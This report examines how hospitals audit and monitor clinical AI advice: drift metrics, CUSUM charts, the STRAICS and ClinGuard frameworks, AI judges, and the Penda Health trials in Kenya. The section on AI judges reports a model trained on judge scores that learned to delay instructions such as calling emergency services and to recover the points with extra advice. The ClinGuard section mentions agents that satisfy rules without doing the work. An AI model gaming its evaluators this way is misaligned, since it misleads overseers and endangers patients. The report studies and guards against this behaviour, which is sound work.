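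Decision2Care also chooses treatments, and an auditor can trace those choices in the same way. For a patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, it selected a combination containing ceftriaxone, rejected it in an allergy check, rejected a second combination for the same reason and chose a third. Across 355 admissions, 88.2% of its drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the care the hospital documented on the first day. However, a language model judged whether the decisions followed guidelines, and the comparison covered only patients whom all the systems had diagnosed correctly. Some of the scoring rules were also questionable. In the separate count of indicated treatments, the researchers followed a benchmark's rule that every patient with diverticulitis needs antibiotics, although a guideline they cite allows some patients to go without.

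The system could also draw only on information already in a patient's record. A report existed for 72% of the CT scans it requested and 15% of the MRIs. For the rest, it received a message that the study was unavailable, because no physician had ordered one. Missing information also makes its treatment choices hard to judge. Decision2Care chose surgery for all 147 appendicitis patients it had diagnosed correctly, while the hospital recorded an operation for 92.5% of them. The other 11 or so may have had good reasons to avoid surgery or may have missed an operation they needed, and their records can't show how they would have fared with one.

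No physician saw these recommendations while treating the patients. The study therefore cannot show how many good recommendations physicians would have rejected, how many bad ones they would have caught, or whether any patients would have recovered faster. Answering those questions requires showing AI recommendations to clinicians during real visits, as researchers did at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya.

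## Continuous monitoring of systems in use

Local validation tests a system on one period's patients, equipment and prescribing habits, all of which can change. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes institutional shift, which occurs when a model moves to a new hospital, from operational shift, which occurs over time within one hospital. Local validation can reveal institutional shift, but detecting operational shift requires repeated testing. The paper's example is a commercial sepsis model that at least one large academic hospital switched off after COVID-19 made the model's predictions worse.

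The pandemic also affected an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System that prompts oncologists to discuss treatment and end-of-life preferences with patients who are likely to die soon. According to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, a routine check found that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths. The oncologist who led the study said the algorithm had failed to prompt these conversations hundreds of times, and some of those patients may have had unnecessary chemotherapy.

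### How a validated system goes wrong

Data drift is a change in the inputs. For example, the warfarin clinic might start treating older patients, or the laboratory might replace the machine that measures INR. The link to the pharmacy might break, so the software stops receiving other doctors' prescriptions.

Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose the hospital's cardiologists start prescribing a heart drug that strengthens warfarin's effect, and the dosing model doesn't account for it. The patients' ages, genes and previous doses look the same, but a 5.5 mg dose now produces a higher INR.

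Clinicians can also change the data by acting on the software's output. When they treat sepsis early, for example, some correct warnings look like false alarms in the records. This does more damage if the hospital retrains the model on those records, because patients whom treatment saved will count as patients who were never in danger, and the new version may stop flagging people like them.

Before it responds, a hospital needs to know which of these has happened. Retraining can correct concept drift, but it is a bad response to a broken pharmacy link because the new version would learn from records that wrongly show almost nobody taking an interacting drug.

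### What a hospital can track

Input data are the easiest thing to track, because the hospital has them immediately and nobody has to judge whether the advice was right. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how patients are distributed across categories now with how they were distributed at validation:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of patients in category i at validation and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 12% of the clinic's patients had an interacting drug on file at validation, but only 1% do this month. Patients with such a drug contribute (0.01 − 0.12) × ln(0.01/0.12) = 0.273 to the PSI, and patients without one contribute (0.99 − 0.88) × ln(0.99/0.88) = 0.013. The total is 0.286, which counts as a large change under most rules of thumb, so someone should check the pharmacy link that day.

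The population stability index (PSI) measures how much the data have changed, not whether the software's advice has got worse. If the share of patients aged 80 or over rises from 30% to 45%, while the share under 65 falls from 20% to 10%, the PSI is 0.135, but the software may still dose older patients well. Conversely, a new heart drug could make the software's doses dangerous while leaving the PSI at zero. Small samples also produce false alarms: with 100 patients a month in ten equal categories, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for losses in performance.

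The main performance measures for a model that predicts risk are discrimination, which the AUROC captures, and calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. Both measures require outcome data, which may arrive months later or be wrong. In *Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Hospitals*, a 2024 assessment of what monitoring would require at a large Norwegian hospital, Ranjbar and Ravn warned that diagnosis codes are often late and inaccurate, and that hospitals keep their data in separate systems that may not be accessible to whoever does the monitoring.

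The most direct way to monitor AI treatment advice is to have experts review a random sample of recommendations and measure the error rate. This method is slow to reveal problems, particularly in subgroups. If a clinic reviews 20 recommendations a week and 5% of its patients have kidney disease, experts will see about one such patient a week. To detect a problem in that group within a reasonable time, the clinic would have to review extra recommendations for patients with kidney disease.

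Override rates are available immediately and cost almost nothing to collect. Al-Horani and Tadesse suggest that hospitals also track how long clinicians take to respond and whether their disagreements cluster, since these patterns may reveal drift before outcomes do. But if the override rate rises from 10% to 20%, the advice may have become worse, or newly hired physicians may be more sceptical. If the rate falls, the advice may have improved, or physicians may have stopped checking it. The hospital should treat either change as a reason to review more cases.

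### Cumulative-sum charts

Suppose 5% of the clinic's recommendations were wrong at validation, and the clinic wants to know quickly if the rate reaches 10%. It reviews 80 recommendations a month and raises an alarm whenever reviewers find at least seven errors. While the error rate is still 5%, the clinic will have a false alarm about one month in ten. It will also miss a doubling of the rate in about three months out of ten.

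A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart makes better use of the same reviews by carrying evidence from one case to the next. It starts at zero. Each wrong recommendation adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693, and each correct one adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054. If the sum would fall below zero, it stays at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Here wₜ is the weight for the latest case. If reviewers find an error, then ten correct recommendations, then another error, the sum rises to 0.69, falls to 0.15 and rises to 0.85. About 13 correct recommendations cancel one error. At a 5% error rate there are on average 19 correct recommendations for each error, so the sum keeps returning to zero, but at 10% there are only nine, so it climbs. Without the floor at zero, a year with few errors would build up a large negative sum, and the chart would take a long time to react when the software got worse.

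The clinic investigates when the sum reaches a threshold it chose in advance. With a lower threshold, it detects problems sooner but gets more false alarms. The averages below are approximate and assume that the sum is zero when the error rate doubles.

| Threshold | Reviews before a false alarm, if the rate stays at 5% | Reviews before a true alarm, if the rate rises to 10% | The same, at 20 reviews a week |
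| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 370 | 65 | A false alarm every 4 months, a delay of 3 weeks |
| 3 | 1,300 | 110 | A false alarm every 15 months, a delay of 5 to 6 weeks |
| 4 | 3,800 | 160 | A false alarm every 4 years, a delay of 8 weeks |
| 5 | 11,000 | 205 | A false alarm every 10 years, a delay of 10 weeks |

If the software makes 200 recommendations a week, choosing a threshold of 4 instead of 3 lets through about 25 more wrong recommendations each time the error rate doubles, but avoids about one false investigation every two years. I would choose 3 for warfarin, because a wrong dose can cause a bleed, while an investigation might take a pharmacist a day or two. A threshold of 5 would be fine for advice about skin cream.

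The chart doesn't show what caused an increase. If the clinic starts accepting patients who are harder to dose, the error rate may rise even though the software works as well as before. Surgical units account for this by adjusting the weights for each patient's risk, and a hospital could do the same if it had enough data to estimate which patients are hard to dose.

### STRAICS and ClinGuard

STRAICS (Socio-Technical Resilience Assurance for Intelligent Clinical Systems), a framework Al-Horani and Tadesse published in July 2026, proposes numerical thresholds for when a hospital should act. One of its measures, the calibration slope, is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate. Another, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

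| Measure | Proposed trigger | Proposed response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population stability index | Above 0.1 | Investigate |
| Population stability index | Above 0.2 | Retrain |
| AUROC | Falls by more than 5% | Review |
| Calibration slope | Deviates by more than 20% | Review |
| Brier score | Rises by more than 15% | Review |
| Time since last training | 6 to 12 months, with at least 5,000 patient encounters | Retrain |

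A breach triggers one of three alerts. Staff investigate after a yellow alert, recalibrate the model after an orange one, and return to the previous version after a red one. People review the clinical impact and the cause before anyone changes the model. The decision table does not specify which breaches should trigger orange alerts and which should trigger red, so a hospital would have to decide.

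All of these numbers are proposals. Al-Horani and Tadesse provide no evidence that patients do better at hospitals that use them, and they say that each hospital must adjust the thresholds to its own patients and tolerance for risk. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* proposes an alert when the PSI exceeds 0.25 or when accuracy differs by more than 10% between subgroups. A PSI of 0.22 would therefore not trigger an alert under this proposal, although it would call for retraining under Al-Horani and Tadesse's.

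Some of the STRAICS triggers would also prompt unnecessary reviews. If sepsis rises from 5% to 6% of patients, the Brier score of a model that gives every patient the average risk rises by 19%, even if the model updates that average perfectly. That is enough to trigger a review, although the model is no worse than before. The retraining rule doesn't suit small clinics either. A clinic with 250 patients who each visit once a month would need 20 months to reach 5,000 encounters.

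The response to a red alert also depends on the hospital being able to restore the old version, which may require the manufacturer's help. In *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), a white paper from Duke University, Joyce, Economou and Silcox recommend that hospitals prepare a substitute workflow before they switch a system on, in case they later have to switch it off. Staff who have relied on dosing software for three years may be slow to calculate doses without it.

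*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) would make some of these responses automatic. It is designed to supervise AI agents that coordinate care, for example by arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility, and does not judge medical advice. It checks each proposed action against fixed rules before it is carried out. It also uses CUSUM charts to compare performance with a baseline from a trial period in which the agent drafts actions but cannot carry them out. If performance deteriorates, ClinGuard reduces what the agent may do without human approval. It also raises an alarm if it starts approving everything, a sensible precaution against an agent that has learned to satisfy the rules without doing the work.

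In bench tests, Wu and colleagues inserted faults into proposed actions. ClinGuard intercepted 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in real ones. It was designed to catch these kinds of faults, so the figures are weak evidence of how well it would catch ordinary errors. No action passed all the checks, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests don't show how often ClinGuard would block useful work. Duke Health plans a trial in which hospital units start using it at randomly assigned times.

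### Language models as auditors

Experts might manage to review 20 recommendations a week, but not 2,000. A language model can read all of them and select the ones a person should check. The hospital gives this model, called an AI judge, each recommendation, the patient's record and criteria written by clinicians, such as whether the dose accounts for every interacting drug. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, and a pharmacist reads the cases it flags. Ordinary code can check arithmetic and maximum doses more reliably, so a judge is useful mainly where checking requires interpretation.

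AI judges can miss serious errors. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, collect evidence from several studies, mostly of medical notes and answers to questions. Across eight designs, judges were little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact missing, although they were good at spotting false additions. In an evaluation of decision support for children, judges giving pass-or-fail verdicts passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Small changes to a judge's instructions can also greatly change its verdicts. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, rewording the instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

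The man on co-trimoxazole is a particularly hard case for an automated judge. If the judge is given the same record as the dosing software, which omits the antibiotic, the recommendation of 5.5 mg will look correct. A person could find the error by telephoning the patient or checking the pharmacy's own records.

The hospital therefore needs people to review a random sample of the cases that the judge did not flag. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 recommendations and flags 500, and pharmacists confirm that 200 of those are wrong. The pharmacists then review 300 of the other 9,500 and find six errors, which suggests that the judge missed about 190. The judge would have agreed with the pharmacists about 95% of the time but caught only about half of the wrong recommendations. Because the sample contained only six errors, the true share caught could be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

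The pharmacists should review the cases without knowing the judge's verdict, because it could sway them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readings in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. To hide the verdict, the hospital can mix flagged and unflagged cases without labels.

A judge also changes the care it measures once its scores affect decisions. If the scores determine which cases a pharmacist sees, errors the judge misses are less likely to be corrected. The effect can spread further when a developer uses the scores to choose between versions of a system or to train a new one. If the criteria don't mention follow-up tests, a version that gives longer explanations but doesn't order the next INR test could score higher than one that orders it, leading the developer to choose the worse version.

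In a study of AI consultations that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, a model trained on the sum of its scores learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and recover the points by adding more advice. Its answers then scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model's, based on physicians' criteria not used in training. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge model and by 13.1 according to a judge from a different model family. It also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Neither study measured harm to patients, and much of this evidence comes from preprints.

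The same concern applies to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), which reports that an AI agent's median quality score rose by about 11 percentage points over seven versions. The developers also used feedback from live use, but the scores helped them decide which changes to keep, so an independent comparison of the first and last versions would be more convincing. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing each new version against the old one on cases not used during development, with reviewers who don't know which version they are reading or how the judge rated it.

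Judges drift too, for example when a company updates the underlying model. The hospital can detect this by running the judge on the same set of old cases every month. Since the cases are fixed, any change in the scores comes from the judge. If the scores stay the same but pharmacists disagree with the judge more often on new cases, the dosing software or the mix of patients has probably changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose tracking these disagreements with a CUSUM chart, though nobody has shown that it works for this purpose.

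### What hospitals have published

Monitoring was rudimentary until recently. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) and found no example of a well-established monitoring programme, even at large academic centres. One expert described a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. When asked who should do the monitoring, the experts were often unsure or named someone else, and several doubted that IT departments or clinicians had the time or expertise. The sample was small and came partly from personal contacts, but their accounts fit the Penn case, where the failure was discovered only after hundreds of missed prompts.

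Some hospitals have published how they monitor AI systems. At Stanford Health Care, each system has a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*). Staff check whether the software runs properly, remains accurate and still benefits anyone. Duke Health added an AI flag to its ordinary system for reporting safety incidents. When someone uses the flag, a clinical reviewer and a member of the AI governance team join the investigation, and dashboards track the number and severity of problems for each system. Joyce and colleagues describe this process in detail but don't report how many failures it has caught.

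The best evidence of a monitoring programme catching a failure comes from note-writing software. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that UW Health in Wisconsin reviewed its system every week. After someone changed a template, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff noticed, redesigned the template and retrained the users. A hospital that checked once a year could have had inaccurate codes for months, and any model that relied on them would have had inaccurate inputs.

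Hospitals also withdraw systems for reasons other than technical failure. A government hospital in Southeast Asia launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and ended it in February 2025 because few people used it and other systems did the same job. Another large health system reported ten deployments and two retirements. Wang and Wang found no study that measured the full cost of withdrawing a system. Their review concerns administrative software, and I know of no hospital that has published a comparable record for treatment advice, covering staffing, costs, errors caught and systems withdrawn.

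### Who can afford it

KFF Health News reported that auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work. Continuous review takes more time. If two pharmacists each spend ten minutes on each of 20 recommendations a week, reviewing one system takes about 350 hours a year, not counting time spent investigating alarms. A hospital with 30 systems would need about six full-time reviewers, though it could reasonably do much less review of systems that can't hurt anyone.

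Published costs are hard to use when budgeting for monitoring. Wang and Wang cite a review in which only 57% of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI included operating costs. Three Taiwanese hospitals reported spending between $1,871 and $2,464 a month to run a system that drafts nurses' handover notes, but this excluded the cost of checking whether the system was right.

Small hospitals are at a particular disadvantage because most of the cost of monitoring doesn't depend on the number of patients. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 3 needs about 110 reviews to detect a doubling of the error rate, whether the hospital treats 300 patients or 30,000. The IHI, a US healthcare quality organisation, describes hospitals that assign a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist to each model, but notes that most health systems don't have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. A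 rural hospital may not employ a data scientist. Larger systems can also buy a commercial monitoring platform, as Inova Health in Virginia did.

Al-Horani and Tadesse suggest that poorer hospitals start with free drift-detection software and occasional manual audits. Hospitals could also pool their data. The American College of Radiology already collects results from certain imaging tools at participating hospitals and reports back to each, and Joyce and colleagues see this as a possible model for other clinical AI. A registry for dosing software could show, long before one clinic had reviewed 110 cases, that a vendor's update had increased errors everywhere. It could also show a small hospital that its results were unusually bad. Somebody at the hospital would still have to find the broken pharmacy link and have the authority to switch the software off until it worked.

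## Trials and experiments on how physicians respond to machine advice

Monitoring can show a hospital whether its physicians override the software more often than last year, but not what they would have prescribed without it. To find that out, researchers give the software's advice to some clinicians and withhold it from others, or record each decision before and after the clinician sees the advice. Most of these studies use invented cases, but two large ones took place in working clinics in Kenya.

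### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a non-physician who diagnoses and prescribes after three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult software checks the officer's work during the visit. Whenever the officer finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the text so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow appears as a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before deciding whether to change the decision.

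*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers who had AI Consult with colleagues who didn't. Penda randomly assigned the tool to half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, the 57 officers with the tool handled 20,589 visits and the 49 without it handled 18,990. For officers without access, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown.

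Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study, so the scoring needed to be independent. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool or the study rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. From March, when Penda began coaching officers to use the tool, those with AI Consult made 12.7% fewer treatment errors (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%) and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (6.9% to 24.2%) than those without it. In absolute terms, treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, and diagnostic errors in about 29% with it and 35% without.

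Those error rates are very high, and some of them reflect disagreement about what counts as an error. Two physicians rating the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether the treatment contained an error (a kappa of 0.22). The raters also saw only the written record, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care, especially for history-taking, where errors fell by 31.8%. But the raters also found fewer wrong medications, which longer notes would not explain so easily.

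The study found no clear benefit to patients. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit and reached about 39%. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour is also a poor guide to good prescribing. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicine they wanted.

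### The "left in red" rate

Penda's managers focused on a single measure, the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the software's last response on some part of the record was still red. It counts unheeded serious warnings, whether the officer disagreed with them, didn't read them or never saw them.

At first the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who could see the alerts left about as many unresolved as officers who couldn't. Penda's reviewers thought most of the alerts were sound. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached officers individually. Each officer also received their own left-in-red rate and decile among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it. The share of visits with a red first response also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests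 that officers had learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them.

The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% before the coaching and 12.7% afterwards. The increase is encouraging, but the confidence intervals overlap, and Penda had also fixed a technical problem that was delaying the alerts. An officer can also clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes, because AI Consult has access only to what the officer types.

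Korom and colleagues compared the colours with the physicians' ratings. The raters found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the treatment was left in red, 54.0% where it was left in yellow and 33.6% where it was green. Red treatment alerts are therefore informative, although the raters found the treatment acceptable in nearly a third of the visits left in red. The colours did not help identify errors in diagnostic tests, where the error rate was around 30% for all three.

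### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI Consult prevented treatment failure. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the design or analysis.

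Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result therefore depends on the adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics (one contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group), but the 23% reduction is not established.

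The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic because the tool changes a minority of decisions and most patients recover anyway. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Some officers in the control group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study, which had ended only days before, and kept the habits they learned from it.

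Six Kenyan family physicians rated treatment plans as more appropriate in the AI group, with 71% higher odds of a better rating. The part of the trial most useful to an auditor is their review of 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Then they judged whether the officer's response had been justified.

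| Officer's response to the advice | Alerts | Responses the panel judged justified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed in full | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed in part | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Officers in this trial had no extra incentive to comply, and they followed the advice in full only a fifth of the time. The panel judged nearly all of their refusals unjustified. It saw the record and the advice but not the patient, so a refusal would have looked unjustified if the officer had a good reason but hadn't written it down. Unrecorded reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 214 unjustified refusals.

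### When the advice is deliberately wrong

The Kenyan studies contain too little bad advice to show how well clinicians catch it. Experimenters can plant errors in invented cases without putting patients at risk.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the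 three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points on average.

Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. Because the trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without advice, it shows that errors do harm but not whether physicians would have been better off without the software.

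Experience offers some protection against incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, breaks down the results of the mammogram experiment by readers' experience. The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12 cases, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The drop among inexperienced readers should alarm hospitals that rely on junior staff to catch the software's errors at night.

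Evidence that looks convincing can mislead physicians. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, mostly on diagnosis and treatment. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

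Chanda and colleagues then separated good reliance from bad. Physicians switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their correct answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. In these latter cases, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the model may be more inclined to see support in the sources. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that adding citations makes advice safe.

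### Experiments on treatment choices

Results on diagnosis may not carry over to treatment, because a diagnosis usually has a right answer, while a treatment plan often involves a trade-off. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians diagnostic cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, reports scores for the 50 physicians of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 points with an uncertainty range of −4 to 8.

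Access to GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about treatment and testing in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). In the study, 92 physicians worked through five cases, half of the physicians with GPT-4 and half with conventional resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on a marking scheme developed by experts, against 35.7% for the others, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

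The marking scheme gave credit for good answers but deducted nothing for bad ones, which favours anyone with a tool that produces long lists of suggestions. Adjusting for answer length reduced the advantage of using GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. Separate ratings of possible harm differed little, with severe harm judged possible in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

The closest experimental parallel to the warfarin clinic comes from intensive care, where physicians also have to choose a dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis in a computer-based experiment. Seeing an AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with doctors who saw no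 recommendation for the same patient. The shift was about the same (85 ml) when the recommendation came with an explanation of which data had driven it. How useful doctors found the explanations did not predict whether they followed the advice, so surveying staff is a poor substitute for examining what they prescribe.

The same group then moved the task to a simulated ward, with a mannequin, charts and a researcher playing the nurse (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). In the experiment, 38 physicians prescribed before and after seeing advice that the researchers had written. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and said whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% when requests for a senior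 opinion are also counted.

The physicians did far better than the mammogram readers, but their test was easier. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. Eye-tracking showed that they looked longer at the unsafe recommendations but didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. They recognised bizarre doses on sight, but might miss an unsafe dose that looks ordinary, such as 5.5 mg of warfarin for a man who has just started co-trimoxazole.

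### Working out reliance

Suppose a hospital reviews 100 recommendations, each a choice between two treatments, and finds that the software was right in 80.

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician followed | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Physician overrode | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The physicians agree with the software 84% of the time and follow 90% of its good advice, but they catch only 8 of its 20 errors (40%). Half of their 16 overrides are mistakes, so the good and bad ones cancel out. In total, 80 patients get the right treatment (72 + 8), as many as if the hospital had let the software decide alone.

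Physicians using GPT-4 did no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, describes a similar result from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians who used AI outperformed those who used conventional resources but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

The table can't establish that automation bias caused the 12 missed errors, because it doesn't show what the physicians would have decided without the software. Suppose that, unaided, they would have chosen correctly in 60 of the 80 cases where the software was right and 10 of the 20 where it was wrong, for a total of 70. The advice then corrected 12 of their mistakes (from 60 to 72) and led them to abandon 2 correct decisions (from 10 to 8), for a net gain of 10 correctly treated patients. In 10 of the 12 missed errors, the physician would have made the same mistake anyway.

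Suppose instead that the physicians would have been right in 70 of the 80 cases and 18 of the 20. The final table is identical, but the advice corrected 2 mistakes and caused 10. The physicians would have treated 88 patients correctly without the software and treated only 80 correctly with it, so the hospital should switch it off. An auditor who sees only the final decisions can't tell these two hospitals apart.

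In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across the threshold used in the study. This corrected an error in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38.

### The dispute over autonomy

Many physicians believe that the final decision should be theirs. The American Medical Association (AMA) has adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not decide for them, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". This view has a clinical basis, because the best next step can depend on a patient's circumstances and wishes. The paper on the GPT-4 management trial gives the example of a 2 cm nodule found by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return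 for an appointment, a scan for someone who wants to avoid a procedure, and repeated imaging for someone who does not have long to live. Software that recognises the nodule can take these differences into account only if someone has recorded them.

The software sometimes overlooks information that staff have entered. One of Penda's officers complained that AI Consult gave a red alert for injected drugs after the officer had recorded that the patient vomited everything. Following that advice would have meant prescribing tablets the patient couldn't keep down.

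The opposing argument is that a physician's independence harms patients when the machine's advice is better. During the first Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts that recommended rechecking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the officer saw the alerts, because they were not yet reliably visible. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the hidden software had logged red alerts that recommended examining the heart and lungs more closely. Acting on a warning may have spared another patient harm. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an officer credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed.

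The Kenyan panel found only 8% of refusals justified, which strongly supports this second argument. But in the Seoul emergency department, reviewers found 96% of overrides justified. The obvious explanation is the quality of the alerts. Most of Seoul's were irrelevant to the patient, while Penda had spent months adjusting AI Consult so that red appeared only for serious problems. The comparison is rough because the clinicians, patients and reviewers also differed, but a gap this wide means there is no general answer to whether physicians should defer. A hospital has to measure how often its own physicians are right when they disagree with a particular system. Any proposal to make such software mandatory faces the same difficulty.

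The experiments provide much less evidence about patients' preferences. A written case has no patient to ask, and the Kenyan panel could consider a preference only if the officer had recorded it. If the man at the warfarin clinic understands his risk of a stroke and still refuses a higher dose because his brother died of a bleed, the physician who keeps him on 5 mg has not made an error, whatever the reviewers think of the dose. The audit should count this as the patient's decision so that physicians who listen to patients don't look worse than those who don't.

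Physicians' belief that they decide independently doesn't prove that they do. The intensive-care doctors' doses shifted regardless of their views on AI. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports a small set of interviews in which most physicians did not fear losing autonomy, though they mentioned loss of skill and pressure to cut costs as risks. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany. Most insisted that the decision remained theirs, but three recalled cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly swayed.

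*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in live care in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a model's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's help from the notes of those who hadn't. This is reassuring evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would not reveal a handful of wrong suggestions that physicians had accepted.

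### Asking before the advice, and asking why

The most direct way to learn what the advice changed is to have the physician record a decision before seeing it. The warfarin physician would enter 5 mg, see the recommendation of 5.5 mg, and then enter a final dose. An auditor could then tell apart the two hospitals in the worked example.

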